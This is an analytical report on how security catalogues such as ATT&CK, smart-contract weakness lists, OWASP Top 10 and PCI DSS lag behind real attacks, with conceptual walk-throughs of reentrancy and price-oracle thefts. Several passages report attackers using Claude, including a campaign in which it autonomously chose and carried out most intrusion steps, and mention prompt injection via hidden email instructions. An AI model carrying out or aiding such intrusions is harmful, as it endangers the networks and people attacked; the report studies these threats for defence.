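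These figures describe what attackers want an AI model's help with, which may differ from what they do most often. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Their results again show that frequency is a poor guide to danger. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a network, but those accounts averaged a risk score of 56.4 on Anthropic's 0-to-100 scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

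A persistence forecast would have missed ClickFix, which barely existed in 2023. Red Canary's *Malicious Copy and Paste* ranks it eighth among the techniques that the security company detected in 2025, with 13.9% of its customers affected. According to Microsoft figures cited by Information Security Buzz, ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial access attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Microsoft's covers only the first step of an attack. Both still suggest that a defender who prepared only for the leading techniques of 2023 would have overlooked one of the main threats of 2025.

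As with the Top 25, changes to the catalogue make comparisons over time harder. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion, which had been the largest in Anthropic's data, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The security company Elastic explains in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* how customers can move their own detection rules to the new tactics.

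### Missing links between techniques and vulnerabilities

Defenders who learn that attackers are using a technique often can't use ATT&CK to find out which vulnerabilities to fix. In the doctoral dissertation *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers*, Othman (2026) describes ATT&CK and CVE as only partly connected, with many relationships undocumented.

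Othman used language models to turn each description of an attack or vulnerability into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The system then ranked vulnerabilities by their similarity to each attack. Othman compared 14 models and found that ATT&CK's descriptions of techniques gave better results than descriptions of broader tactics or more detailed accounts of particular attacks. A manual check confirmed 275 suggested links that were missing from MITRE's catalogues, and MITRE later added many of them.

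The 275 links show that the catalogues are incomplete, but a link based on similar wording doesn't show that anyone has used that vulnerability in an attack. Many techniques also have no vulnerability to link to. Voice phishing, ClickFix and repeated approval requests work on software without a flaw, because the user does what the attacker wants. Some of the separation between ATT&CK and CVE therefore exists because some attacks target people rather than code.

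### From a named threat to a defence

Lag matters more if people wait for a threat to have an agreed name before they respond. Elovici and Rokach (2014), in *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, looked at how soon papers and patents appeared on five named threats. The first scientific paper came within two years of the first report in every case, and usually after about one. Patents took longer:

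| Threat | First reported | First scientific paper | First patent application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded intrusions) | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 |
| Distributed denial of service (flooding a site from many computers) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 |
| Phishing | 1987 | 1988 | 2004 |

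Elovici and Rokach assumed that a product takes at least another year after the patent application, and concluded that systems may lack good protection for two to three years. Their dates imply a longer wait. The shortest gap before a patent application is two years and the median is five, so products would have taken at least three years in every case and about six in the median case. The date for phishing is uncertain because their text puts the first incident in 1996, but even then the patent would have come eight years later.

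Patents are a poor measure of defence, though, because programmers could prevent SQL injection without buying a patented product. Elovici and Rokach also didn't compare named threats with unnamed ones. They argue that defining a class of threat helps people share information about defences. This is plausible, but a rise in attacks could lead to both the name and the research.

MITRE usually adopts names that are already in use. ClickFix had its name by June 2024, ten months before its ATT&CK entry, and security companies were already tracking it. So a late entry probably delays the response less than the lag figures suggest. The entry adds a common ID number, which lets a company match one supplier's report to another's detection rule.

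### Benefits and costs of relying on evidence

The main argument for relying on observed attacks is that defenders have limited time. Strom and colleagues want to exclude theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. MITRE cites public sources for the groups it associates with a technique, so readers can check the evidence and see whether those groups attack organisations like theirs. A catalogue full of speculative entries would be longer, harder to check, and less useful as a shared vocabulary for the people who detect attacks and those who simulate them.

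ATT&CK has little to offer on attacks that nobody has seen or reported. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never disclose the vast majority of discovered incidents. They also note fewer reports of attacks by persistent groups on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so a short list of techniques for a system may only mean that few people have looked. For fields with almost no known attacks, such as building control systems, they accept that a similar catalogue might have to rely heavily on theory and authorised test attacks, but they would not call it an ATT&CK model.

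ATT&CK can also miss an important feature of an attack even when it lists every technique used. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to ATT&CK categories. One account in the data belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out most stages of the attacks and decided what to do next. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. ATT&CK had an entry for each step but none for an AI system that chose and combined the steps on its own. MITRE added several AI-related techniques in October 2026, 11 months after the disclosure.

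MITRE has tried a compromise in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since 2025, each ATLAS technique has had a label showing whether it has been shown only in research, demonstrated on realistic systems, or used by real attackers (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The same labels would let ATT&CK include more techniques before their first known use without presenting them as established threats. They would also let researchers count how many of those techniques attackers later adopted.

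## Smart contract weakness lists and the thefts that followed

Many victims never disclose attacks on their networks, which limits any test of ATT&CK. Thefts from smart contracts are much harder to hide. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. People send the program money, usually in a cryptocurrency such as ether, and it pays the money out according to its code. Anyone can look up the transactions and add up what a thief took.

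The first lists of smart contract weaknesses date from 2018, when there was much less to steal than a few years later. Most of the attacks came after 2020, and many targeted financial services that had barely existed when the lists were written.

### The DAO theft and the first two lists

In June 2016 an attacker drained the DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. *OpenSCV* (2023) puts the loss at 3.5 million ether, about $50 million at the time. The theft was so large that most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger and return the money.

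The attacker used a flaw called reentrancy. Suppose a contract holds 100 ether, 1 of which belongs to the attacker, who asks to withdraw it. The contract checks the attacker's balance, sends 1 ether, and only then sets the balance to zero. But the recipient can also be a contract, and its code runs as soon as the ether arrives. The attacker's code then requests another withdrawal. The balance is still 1, so the contract pays again, and this repeats until the money is gone. Programmers can prevent the attack by setting the balance to zero before sending anything.

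NCC Group, a security company, put reentrancy first in its Decentralized Application Security Project (DASP) Top 10. Its announcement of the project (NCC Group, 2018) cited the DAO theft and two flaws in Parity's digital wallets, one of which let attackers steal more than 150,000 ether. The company wanted to do for smart contracts what OWASP had done for web applications. One of the creators wrote in a blog post, *Decentralized Application Security Project* (2018), that they had chosen the most damaging or surprising flaws they had seen in attacks and in their own audits. The list was therefore mainly a record of past problems. Its tenth class, "Unknowns", covers vulnerabilities not yet discovered, so it cannot be wrong and gives programmers nothing to check.

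Wagner (2018) proposed the Smart Contract Weakness Classification (SWC) Registry, a catalogue in the style of CWE, in *EIP-1470* because CWE had no entries specific to smart contracts. The registry's entries are easy to act on. The one for reentrancy, for example, includes a sample contract with the flaw and a corrected version (ConsenSys Diligence, *All smart contract security issues in one place*, 2019).

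The SWC Registry has had no new entries since 2020. Its maintainers warn that it may contain "crucial omissions" and direct readers to a newer specification. Researchers still use both SWC and DASP. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) uses DASP's classes, and *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) labels flaws with SWC numbers.

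### Price oracle manipulation

A lending contract lets people borrow against a deposit, so it needs a price for the deposit, which it gets from a price oracle. The oracle is often an exchange contract that holds a pool of two currencies and sets the price by the ratio between them. In a common design, every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, give an example based on a $3.1 million theft from the lending service Deus Finance. A pool holds 100 ether and $400,000 in digital dollars, so one ether costs $4,000. Bob has deposited 100 ether with the lender and borrowed $100,000. If a debt exceeds 80% of the deposit's value, anyone may pay it off and take the deposit. Bob's debt is only 25% of his deposit, so he should be safe. With a little detail added about the loans, the attack goes like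 this:

1. Alice borrows 100 ether and $100,000.
2. She sells the 100 ether to the pool for $200,000. The pool now holds 200 ether and $200,000, which multiply to the same number as before, and the price has fallen to $1,000.
3. The lending contract reads the new price and values Bob's deposit at $100,000. His debt is now over the limit, so Alice pays it off with the borrowed $100,000 and takes his 100 ether.
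4. She buys 100 ether back from the pool for $200,000, which restores the old price.

Alice now has 200 ether and owes 100 ether and $100,000. At the true price her profit is $300,000, before fees.

The attacker needs almost no money of her own, because she can use a flash loan, which she must repay within a single transaction. If she doesn't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. Other traders can't correct the price between her steps, because the steps all happen in that transaction. A lender can protect itself by using an average price over a longer period, because a price that lasts for only one transaction doesn't affect that average.

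Neither of the two early lists, DASP with its nine specific classes and the SWC Registry with its 37 entries, includes this attack. The closest entries concern the order of transactions, and someone who followed them would have no reason to question where a price came from.

SWC's editors stopped adding entries in the year price oracle attacks became common, although they had some warning of them. In September 2019 a researcher known as samczsun showed that the lending service bZx relied on a price that an attacker could manipulate, and in February 2020 attackers stole from bZx twice. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) found that 9 of the 20 incidents in its sample exploited a price oracle.

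The lists also left out stolen administrator keys. A key is a secret number that authorises transactions, and some keys let their holders change a contract or withdraw its funds. DASP's access control class and SWC's entries on unprotected withdrawals cover contracts that don't check who is giving an instruction, but a thief with the right key can pass even a correct check. SWC deliberately excluded such thefts because it covers only weaknesses in a contract's code.

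### DASP's classes against 127 attacks

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) collects 181 incidents in decentralised finance (financial services built on smart contracts) from April 2018 to April 2022. Losses totalled at least $3.24 billion. The paper labels the cause of each incident and compares the results with 77 academic papers and 30 audit reports.

Zhou and colleagues found 28 cases of oracle manipulation and 22 of stolen keys or wallets, but only 12 of reentrancy. Researchers' priorities were almost the reverse, with 31 papers addressing reentrancy, four oracle manipulation and three stolen keys. Zhou and colleagues call oracle attacks the most frequent type, although their table lists 44 incidents caused by missing logic or checks. That class is nearly as broad as CWE's improper input validation, so oracle manipulation was probably the most common specific cause.

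Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, took the 127 attacks in this collection that exploited a contract's code or the design of a financial service. This removed the key thefts. Matching their categories to DASP's nine specific classes gives a rough measure of the list's coverage:

| DASP class | What goes wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | The recipient calls the contract again before it updates its records | 13 |
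| Access control | The contract lets the wrong people use a function | 13 |
| Arithmetic | A number grows too large or small for its storage space and wraps around | 0 |
| Unchecked calls | The contract ignores the failure of a payment or other call | 0 |
| Denial of service | An attacker makes a function too costly to run | 0 |
| Bad randomness | An attacker can predict a "random" number | 0 |
| Front running | An attacker gets a transaction in ahead of someone else's | 2 |
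| Time manipulation | The contract trusts a time that a block's creator can adjust | 0 |
| Short address | The contract misreads an address that is too short | 0 |

The nine classes account for at most 28 attacks, or 22%. Oracle manipulation, which isn't on the list, accounts for 29. On a generous reading, some of the 42 attacks caused by missing logic or checks could count as access control failures, but most of the nine classes would still match no attacks.

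The categories with zeros may still have belonged on DASP's list. Attackers exploited arithmetic overflows in 2018, but since December 2020 Solidity, the main language for these contracts, has checked for them automatically. This is one of the clearer cases of a defence removing a class of attack, though it is unknown whether DASP influenced the change. Zhou and colleagues also excluded gambling and game contracts, which are the most likely to depend on random numbers, so their data can't show whether bad randomness belonged on the list.

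### What detection tools could have prevented

To find out how many of the 127 attacks automatic tools could have prevented, Chaliasos and colleagues ran five tools on the attacked contracts and checked whether any of them reported the weakness the attacker had used. The tools had checks for the types of weakness behind 32 of the attacks but detected the weakness in only 11, all of them reentrancy attacks. Those 11 made up just under 9% of the attacks (Chaliasos and colleagues give 8%) and about $150 million of the $2.3 billion lost. The tools also reported possible overflows 69 times, although none of the attacks used one.

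This figure measures how well the tools detected attacks, not how well the lists anticipated them. The tools failed on access control, catching none of the 13 attacks in that DASP class even though all five had some check for it. For oracle manipulation, the list failed as well, since programmers could have learned from an entry to use averaged prices even if no tool could find the mistake. A tool that only examines code cannot detect the risk of stolen keys, because the code may have no flaw, but a list can still include advice for owners on protecting their keys.

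The two kinds of failure are probably related. One of Wagner's goals for SWC was to improve analysis tools, and a company that builds a tool around a list has less reason to look for weaknesses outside it.

Zhang and colleagues used a more generous test, which assumed that detection tools worked perfectly. They collected 516 bugs, 462 from contests in which auditors competed for prizes by finding bugs in contracts before release, and 54 from reports on contracts already in use. They excluded insider attacks and those involving systems outside the blockchain, which left 385. About 80% of these were of types that none of 37 existing tools and methods could detect. Programmers may already have used the tools to remove the easier bugs, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless.

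For weakness lists, the more important result is that the bugs auditors found in contests differed from those in contracts already in use. Among bugs the tools could not detect, oracle manipulation made up only 6% of those from the contests, the smallest share of the seven types, but 34% of those in live contracts, the largest share. (Ethical hackers reported some of the live-contract bugs for a reward.) In three-quarters of the oracle cases from the contests, only one auditor noticed the problem, which helps explain how such bugs survived until release. A list based on audit findings would have ranked oracle manipulation last when attackers were using it most. OWASP's web Top 10 risks the same error when it ranks weaknesses by how often testers find them.

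### Stolen keys and the Bybit theft

Some of the largest thefts required no mistake in a contract's code. In March 2022 attackers obtained five of the nine keys that controlled Ronin, a bridge for moving money between blockchains, and took more than $600 million.

Multi-signature wallets are a common protection. *Smart contract security* explains that they pay out only when enough key holders approve, for example three out of five. Stealing one key is therefore not enough. But key holders have to read what they are approving on a screen, which attackers began to target.

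On 21 February 2025, employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer from a multi-signature wallet. Attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the wallet's supplier, and altered the website that Bybit used for approvals. The website displayed the expected transfer but gave the employees a different transaction to sign. That transaction replaced the wallet's code with code that let the attackers take about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

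Matching the Bybit theft to the early SWC entry "Delegatecall to Untrusted Callee" would overstate how well the registry anticipated it. The transaction did make the wallet run code from an attacker's contract, but the wallet was designed to run other code when its owners approved, and they had approved. A programmer who followed the entry would have checked the contract for flaws, not the supplier's website.

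Attackers had used the same method before 2025. In October 2024 they infected the computers of developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service, so that the screens showed harmless transactions while the developers signed harmful ones. Radiant lost about $50 million.

### OWASP's smart contract lists

OWASP started a separate Top 10 for smart contracts in 2023. The first edition, OWASP (2023), ranks reentrancy, integer overflow and timestamp dependence as the top three. It includes eight of DASP's nine specific classes under the same or similar names. It omits oracle manipulation, although attackers had been using it for three years and Zhou and colleagues had published their figures the year before.

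OWASP added oracle manipulation, flash loan attacks and lack of input validation to its list in 2025, according to DashSecurity's *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 2025*. OWASP also removed timestamp dependence, front running and gas limits. Oracle manipulation was added about two years after OWASP's first edition and about five years after the bZx thefts. The new categories overlap, because a flash loan funds an attack, and the flaw being exploited is often that the contract trusted a price it shouldn't have.

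OWASP describes the 2026 edition as a projection of the 2025 data into the near future, so this list does offer a forecast. Eight of its ten headings repeat those of 2025, much as in OWASP's web list. The two new headings are arithmetic errors and weaknesses in proxies, the small contracts that let developers replace a service's code after release. The proxy heading was added well after its best-known case, in August 2022, when a faulty upgrade made Nomad, another bridge, accept every message as genuine, and people took about $190 million.

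No heading in the 2026 edition names stolen keys or compromised signing screens. *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 2026*, a guide by the security company Zealynx, reports that OWASP based the list on 122 incidents in 2025, with about $905 million in "contract-only losses". That total can't include the Bybit theft, which was larger. This scope is reasonable for a list that tells programmers how to write contracts, but an exchange that used it to plan security spending would find nothing about how Bybit lost its money. Access control ranks first, which could mislead such a reader, because better permission checks in the code would not have stopped Bybit's own employees from approving the transaction.

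### Ranking by incidents and by money lost

Zhou and colleagues counted 50 incidents at yield farms, services that move deposits around in search of high returns, and only 10 at bridges. Losses were almost the same, at $868 million for yield farms and $860 million for bridges. Bridges rank far down the list by number of incidents but close to the top by money lost.

The choice also affects how much the tools appear to cover. They had checks for the weaknesses behind 25% of the attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues studied, but those attacks accounted for only 12% of the losses.

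Arithmetic mistakes are a more recent example. In May 2025 a faulty overflow check cost the exchange Cetus about $220 million, and that November a rounding error cost another exchange, Balancer, more than $100 million. If OWASP's total for the year includes both thefts, they account for over a third of it. Yet the 2026 list ranks arithmetic errors only seventh, reentrancy eighth and integer overflow ninth.

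The size of a loss often depends more on how much money the victim held than on the type of mistake. The oracle flaw that cost Deus Finance $3.1 million could have cost a larger lender a hundred times as much. Ranking mistakes by number of incidents is therefore usually more useful to a programmer deciding which ones to look for. An exchange or an insurer has more reason to rank by money lost, because one large theft can outweigh a hundred small ones.

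Rankings by money are also less stable. Zhang and colleagues examined 28 attacks from early 2022 that took $265 million in total, and $211 million of that came from five attacks on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady price. DashSecurity attributes $953 million of the $1.42 billion lost in 2024 to access control, but a few large thefts can produce a figure like that. If a ranking by money for 2025 included attacks outside the contract code, the Bybit theft alone would put compromised signing screens at or near the top. Publishing several years of losses alongside the number of incidents would show whether such a rank reflects a pattern or a single theft.

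## Security lists used as audit requirements and coverage scores

Card companies require shops that take card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which for years copied its list of coding mistakes from the OWASP Top 10. These shops are therefore less free than other companies to switch to a better list. An assessor quoted in *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) put the fines for noncompliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem. Such fines give companies a strong reason to act on a list, which awareness alone often failed to do, but also a reason to do only what an auditor will check.

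### How an awareness list became a requirement

Visa led the development of the first version of PCI DSS in 2004, and five card companies formed the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to manage the standard. According to SC Magazine's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*, the original draft required companies to test their web applications for all ten of OWASP's classes. A blog post, *Application Security* (2007), reproduces a later requirement to base development on "secure coding guidelines such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines". The first seven mistakes listed under that requirement are the first seven headings of OWASP's 2004 Top 10, in order.

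The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2009) lists the ten headings of OWASP's 2007 Top 10, again in order. A note adds that if OWASP updates its guide, "the current version must be used". The Council recommended the OWASP Guide, a separate, book-length manual on secure programming, but turned the Top 10 into numbered requirements, probably because an auditor can work through ten headings much more easily than a book.

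A year later, the PCI Security Standards Council tied its standard less closely to OWASP. Its *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010) cites OWASP as one example of good practice, alongside the CWE Top 25 and CERT's coding rules. The Council now had its own list of nine items, which left out broken authentication although OWASP had ranked it third that year. The Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) has the same nine items plus broken authentication.

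The current edition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), replaces the ten items with six broad groups of attacks, such as injection and attacks on access control. It requires programmers to have methods "to prevent or mitigate common software attacks" of these kinds. It lists OWASP in a table of outside organisations whose material is "provided as information only".

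OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and "the bare minimum" for anyone who wants a coding or testing standard. It recommends that they use its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a much longer set of testable requirements. The ASVS is still maintained, and arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 5.0.0 to May 2025. OWASP discourages tool makers from claiming full coverage of the Top 10 "because it's simply untrue".

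*OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security company NVISO, gives another reason to take this advice. Half of the ten categories now cover more than 30 CWE types each, so a customer who orders a test "according to the Top 10" has hardly specified what to test. Many people order such tests anyway. SC Media calls the Top 10 the "optimal testing framework" for companies preparing for a PCI DSS audit. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (March 2026) links the 2025 headings to a catalogue of security controls, which makes the headings easier to turn into audit items.

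### Work on what the auditor will check

A company that reviews its code only for the listed mistakes can miss a problem that matters more to its business. *Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements*, from the security testing firm NetSPI, gives an example involving the 2010 OWASP Top 10. A shop must delete the data from a card's magnetic stripe once the bank has authorised the payment. None of the ten categories covers this rule, because storing data for too long is not a general weakness of web applications. A reviewer who checked only for those categories could approve a program that kept the stripe data, which card thieves want.

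Audit schedules also affect when organisations do security work. The assessor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues said that organisations often put off repairs and then assign one or two people to them full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. At New York City's cybersecurity agency, preparing for a tax-data audit took the compliance team and several technicians about four months. Much of this work may be useful, but attackers can exploit weaknesses while repairs are put off.

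Some rules discourage extra protection. In the 2016 edition of PCI DSS, Stevens and colleagues found two checks that an assessor makes only if the company has installed certain wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company without these tools has two fewer checks to fail. They rated this problem as low risk. An expert on the US electric grid described a more serious problem. Power companies can be fined for weaknesses they find and report themselves, which the expert thought discouraged them from looking for more than the rules require.

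### Broad classes and narrow tests

A requirement can name a broad class of attack while the audit tests only a small part of it. In July 2005 MasterCard told the companies that scanned merchants' websites to look for all ten OWASP classes. In March 2006 it reduced the requirement to two, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, explaining that scanners could not detect the others consistently without intrusive tests. SC Magazine objected that MasterCard had weakened the requirement to suit scanning companies it had already approved. MasterCard's explanation was reasonable, but a merchant with a clean scan could easily have thought the scan covered more than it did.

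The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to examine written procedures and interview programmers about the six groups of attacks in the current edition of PCI DSS. These checks establish whether the company has a method for preventing the attacks, but don't test whether its programs resist them. Stanford University IT's *Software Development Secure Coding Guidelines and Training Policy* gives an example of similar evidence. Programmers on Stanford's card payment systems submit a training checklist every year to show that they know secure coding techniques. Other parts of PCI DSS do require code reviews and penetration tests.

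Software makers also publish their own claims of coverage. Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement* lists PCI DSS classes and programming languages in a table, with "Yes" where the company's code scanner enforces the requirement. The entry for injection covers SQL, operating system commands, two other query languages and "other injection flaws". No scanner finds every flaw in such a class. In *Requirement 6.6 Code Reviews and Application Firewalls*, the PCI Security Standards Council had warned companies to confirm what a tool can test before assuming it meets a requirement.

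Logging is even harder to check. According to OWASP, a scanner can detect that a program keeps no log, but it may not be able to determine whether the program records the events that would reveal a serious breach. Penetration testers usually work in a test environment that nobody monitors, so an auditor has to interview staff and review how they handled real incidents to find out whether anyone would respond to an attack.

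### Editions that outlast the threats

PCI DSS shows how slowly a list can change once companies have to comply with it. In November 2017, OWASP added insecure deserialization to its Top 10 and dropped cross-site request forgery. The May 2018 edition of PCI DSS, which remained valid until 31 March 2024, still listed request forgery but not deserialization. The current edition also mentions request forgery, and its closest reference to deserialization is "object" injection.

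The 2018 edition of the PCI Security Standards Council's standard allows, in its text, for vulnerabilities that its list doesn't name. It tells companies to use "the current best practices" if these change, and one item covers any vulnerability that the company rates as high risk. A careful company would therefore have dealt with deserialization. But an assessor had ten numbered items to check, and it takes more effort to show that a company has overlooked something they don't name. Tools can also lag behind the standard. Perforce measured the 2024.2 release of its scanner against the 2018 edition, which expired in 2024.

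Even a new requirement can arrive long after the attacks it addresses. In 2018 criminals altered a script on British Airways' website so that it copied customers' card details as they paid, a method called Magecart after the groups that used it. Qualys' *Your Guide to PCI DSS 4.0.1 Web Application & API Controls* (2025) describes the Council's response, a rule that companies must list, authorise and check every script on a payment page. The Council published the rule in March 2022 and made it compulsory on 31 March 2025, more than six years after the British Airways theft. On the same day it made companies keep an inventory of the outside components in their software, more than three years after the Log4Shell vulnerability showed the need for one.

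These delays give companies time to change their systems, and a standard that changed every month would be impossible to audit. However, the delay in updating a requirement adds to the delay in updating the list it is based on.

Rules can also do harm when experts have changed their minds. Stevens and colleagues found that the US tax authority still required users to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this leads people to write their passwords down near their desks. An organisation not bound by the rule might have made a better decision.

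### Problems found under perfect compliance

Most criticism of compliance concerns companies that cut corners. Stevens and colleagues instead assumed that an organisation had done everything a standard required, word for word, and asked what could still go wrong. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security examined three US standards line by line, with at least three people on each. They rated each problem by its probability and severity:

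| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (federal tax data) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

There were 148 problems in total, 28 of them high or extremely high risk. In PCI DSS, 29 of the 46 problems were processes that the Council had not described in enough detail. For example, it told assessors to look for improperly stored card data on only a sample of systems, although software could easily search them all. Another 10 were ambiguities, including a rule on penetration tests that did not specify who should repair the weaknesses found or by when. PCI DSS also covered only the part of the network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no protection on the rest. An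 attacker might get in there and then move to the part that holds card data.

Four experts who worked with the standards checked 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. All four had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, which supports the study's decision to read them literally. The researchers prioritized the most serious problems instead of choosing the 49 at random, so the same proportions may not hold for the other 99.

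Stevens and colleagues consider the grid standard the strongest of the three, partly because it had the fewest problems, but it is also by far the shortest. It had about 27 problems per 100 controls, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for PCI DSS. The researchers read each document on its own, but the grid expert, who had helped write related standards, rated the problems as less likely because other documents in the same series cover some of them.

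The study shows that a company can satisfy every line of a standard and still have serious weaknesses. It does not measure how often problems in the standards lead to breaches, or whether organisations that follow the standards are safer than others. The researchers found no clear way to report the problems. They contacted the tax authority nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. The group revising PCI DSS was more responsive and changed the section on separating networks.

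### ATT&CK coverage percentages

Companies often turn ATT&CK into a coverage score, though nobody has to pass an audit against it. The score is the share of techniques for which a company has at least one detection rule. A company with rules for 114 of the 227 techniques in version 20 would report about 50% coverage.

Attackers can carry out most techniques in several ways. To copy passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, for example, they might use Mimikatz, a well-known tool made for the purpose. A rule that detects Mimikatz by its file name will miss an attacker who renames the file or uses one of Windows' own tools. A better rule detects any unexpected program that reads the part of memory holding the passwords. This rule is harder to evade, but it will probably produce more false alarms because some legitimate software also reads that memory. Either rule is enough for the technique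 to be counted as covered.

Suppose every technique has five equally common variants and each of the company's rules detects one. With 50% coverage, the company then detects 10% of the variants. If it replaced all its rules with ones that detected all five variants, its coverage score would still be 50%.

MITRE's own work reflects this problem. In 2023 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense published Summiting the Pyramid, a method that grades detection rules by how hard they are to evade. Rules that depend on details such as file names get the lowest grades, and rules that detect something an attacker must do in every version of a technique get the highest. MITRE also tests commercial security products against simulated attacks and publishes the results without overall scores or rankings.

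The best evidence on coverage scores comes from Virkud, Inam and colleagues, who in 2024 compared the detection rules of three commercial products and one open project. They found that many techniques can't be turned into rules at all, so 100% coverage is not a sensible target. Two products that both covered a technique did not necessarily detect the same threats. Even products with rules for the same malware often labelled it with different techniques.

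A coverage score can still help a company find techniques for which it has no rule, but it is much less useful for comparing companies or products. It also gives rare and common techniques equal weight, although a few techniques made up most of the reports in the Sightings project. Detecting several variants of those few would probably help most companies more than adding one rule for each of a hundred others.

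### Benefits of a minimum standard

Without requirements, companies might do even less. The Council describes PCI DSS as "a minimum set of requirements", and many small shops have nobody who could write a better set. In Lynch's *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity* (2018), Dan Medina of the security company Glasswall defends the US government's NIST standards as a good step, but says experienced security staff should be well past them.

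A shared list also saves people from negotiating every test from scratch. Gisela Hinojosa, a tester at Cobalt Labs quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), calls the Top 10 "the standard we use" to train testers, design tests and help customers set priorities. A buyer who knows little about security can put such a standard into a contract, and legislators can refer to one in a law. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework remains voluntary, but the law gives companies in Ohio a legal reason to follow it.

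It is harder to establish whether compliance reduces losses. Critics of PCI DSS point to companies that were breached after passing an audit. Auditors certified Target in September 2013, two months before its breach. According to Out-Law News, the supermarket chain Hannaford also passed its audit before thieves took 4.2 million card numbers. These cases prove that a compliant company can be breached, but not that compliance is useless.

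Defenders of the standard also rely on weak evidence. Verizon, which investigates breaches for its customers, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant with the standard when the breach happened. But few large companies comply with every control every day, and investigators who know there was a breach will look hard for a lapse. A better test would compare the breach rates of similar companies with and without the standard.

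Since 2014, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has offered companies a certificate for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Some of the difference probably comes from which companies choose to get certified. Companies that volunteer for a certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with, and they may differ from the others in size and in how much they have worth stealing. Insurers could reduce this bias by studying companies that got the certificate only because a customer insisted. There should be many such companies, because the government has required the certificate for some of its contracts since 2014. If their claims fell after certification, and those of similar companies without such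 contracts did not, that would be much stronger evidence that the scheme itself reduces claims.

Even a much smaller effect would justify the five protections, because they are cheap. They also depend less on anticipating attacks than a list of threats does. Installing updates promptly protects a company against many flaws that no list had named when the company adopted the policy.

### AI risk lists in law

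Legislators have begun to use lists of AI risks in similar ways. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 resembles Ohio's. A company that discovers through an internal review that it has broken the law has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The NIST guidance lists 12 risks and covers prompt injection under information security. The law refers to the "most recent version", so legislators don't have to amend it each time NIST revises the list. PCI DSS had a similar clause, but its assessors still had an old list to work from.

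The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tries to prevent companies from looking only at listed risks. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also search for other serious risks. Work on the four named risks is easier to check than the search, so companies may put more effort into it, but an assessor can at least ask what the search found.

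The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an older list. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them, where appropriate, against attacks such as tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The European Commission proposed both items in April 2021, about 17 months before prompt injection was named. The second item is broad enough to include prompt injection, but it comes from research on fooling image classifiers and similar systems. An engineer who interpreted it in light of that research might test whether slightly altered pictures cause errors, but not whether the model follows instructions hidden in an email.

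## Machine learning attack taxonomies before prompt injection

Research on fooling classifiers began with spam filters and later shaped the AI Act's wording. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past a filter by changing a few words in a message. A spam filter learns from examples that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, so attackers can tamper with those examples or look for messages that the trained filter misclassifies.

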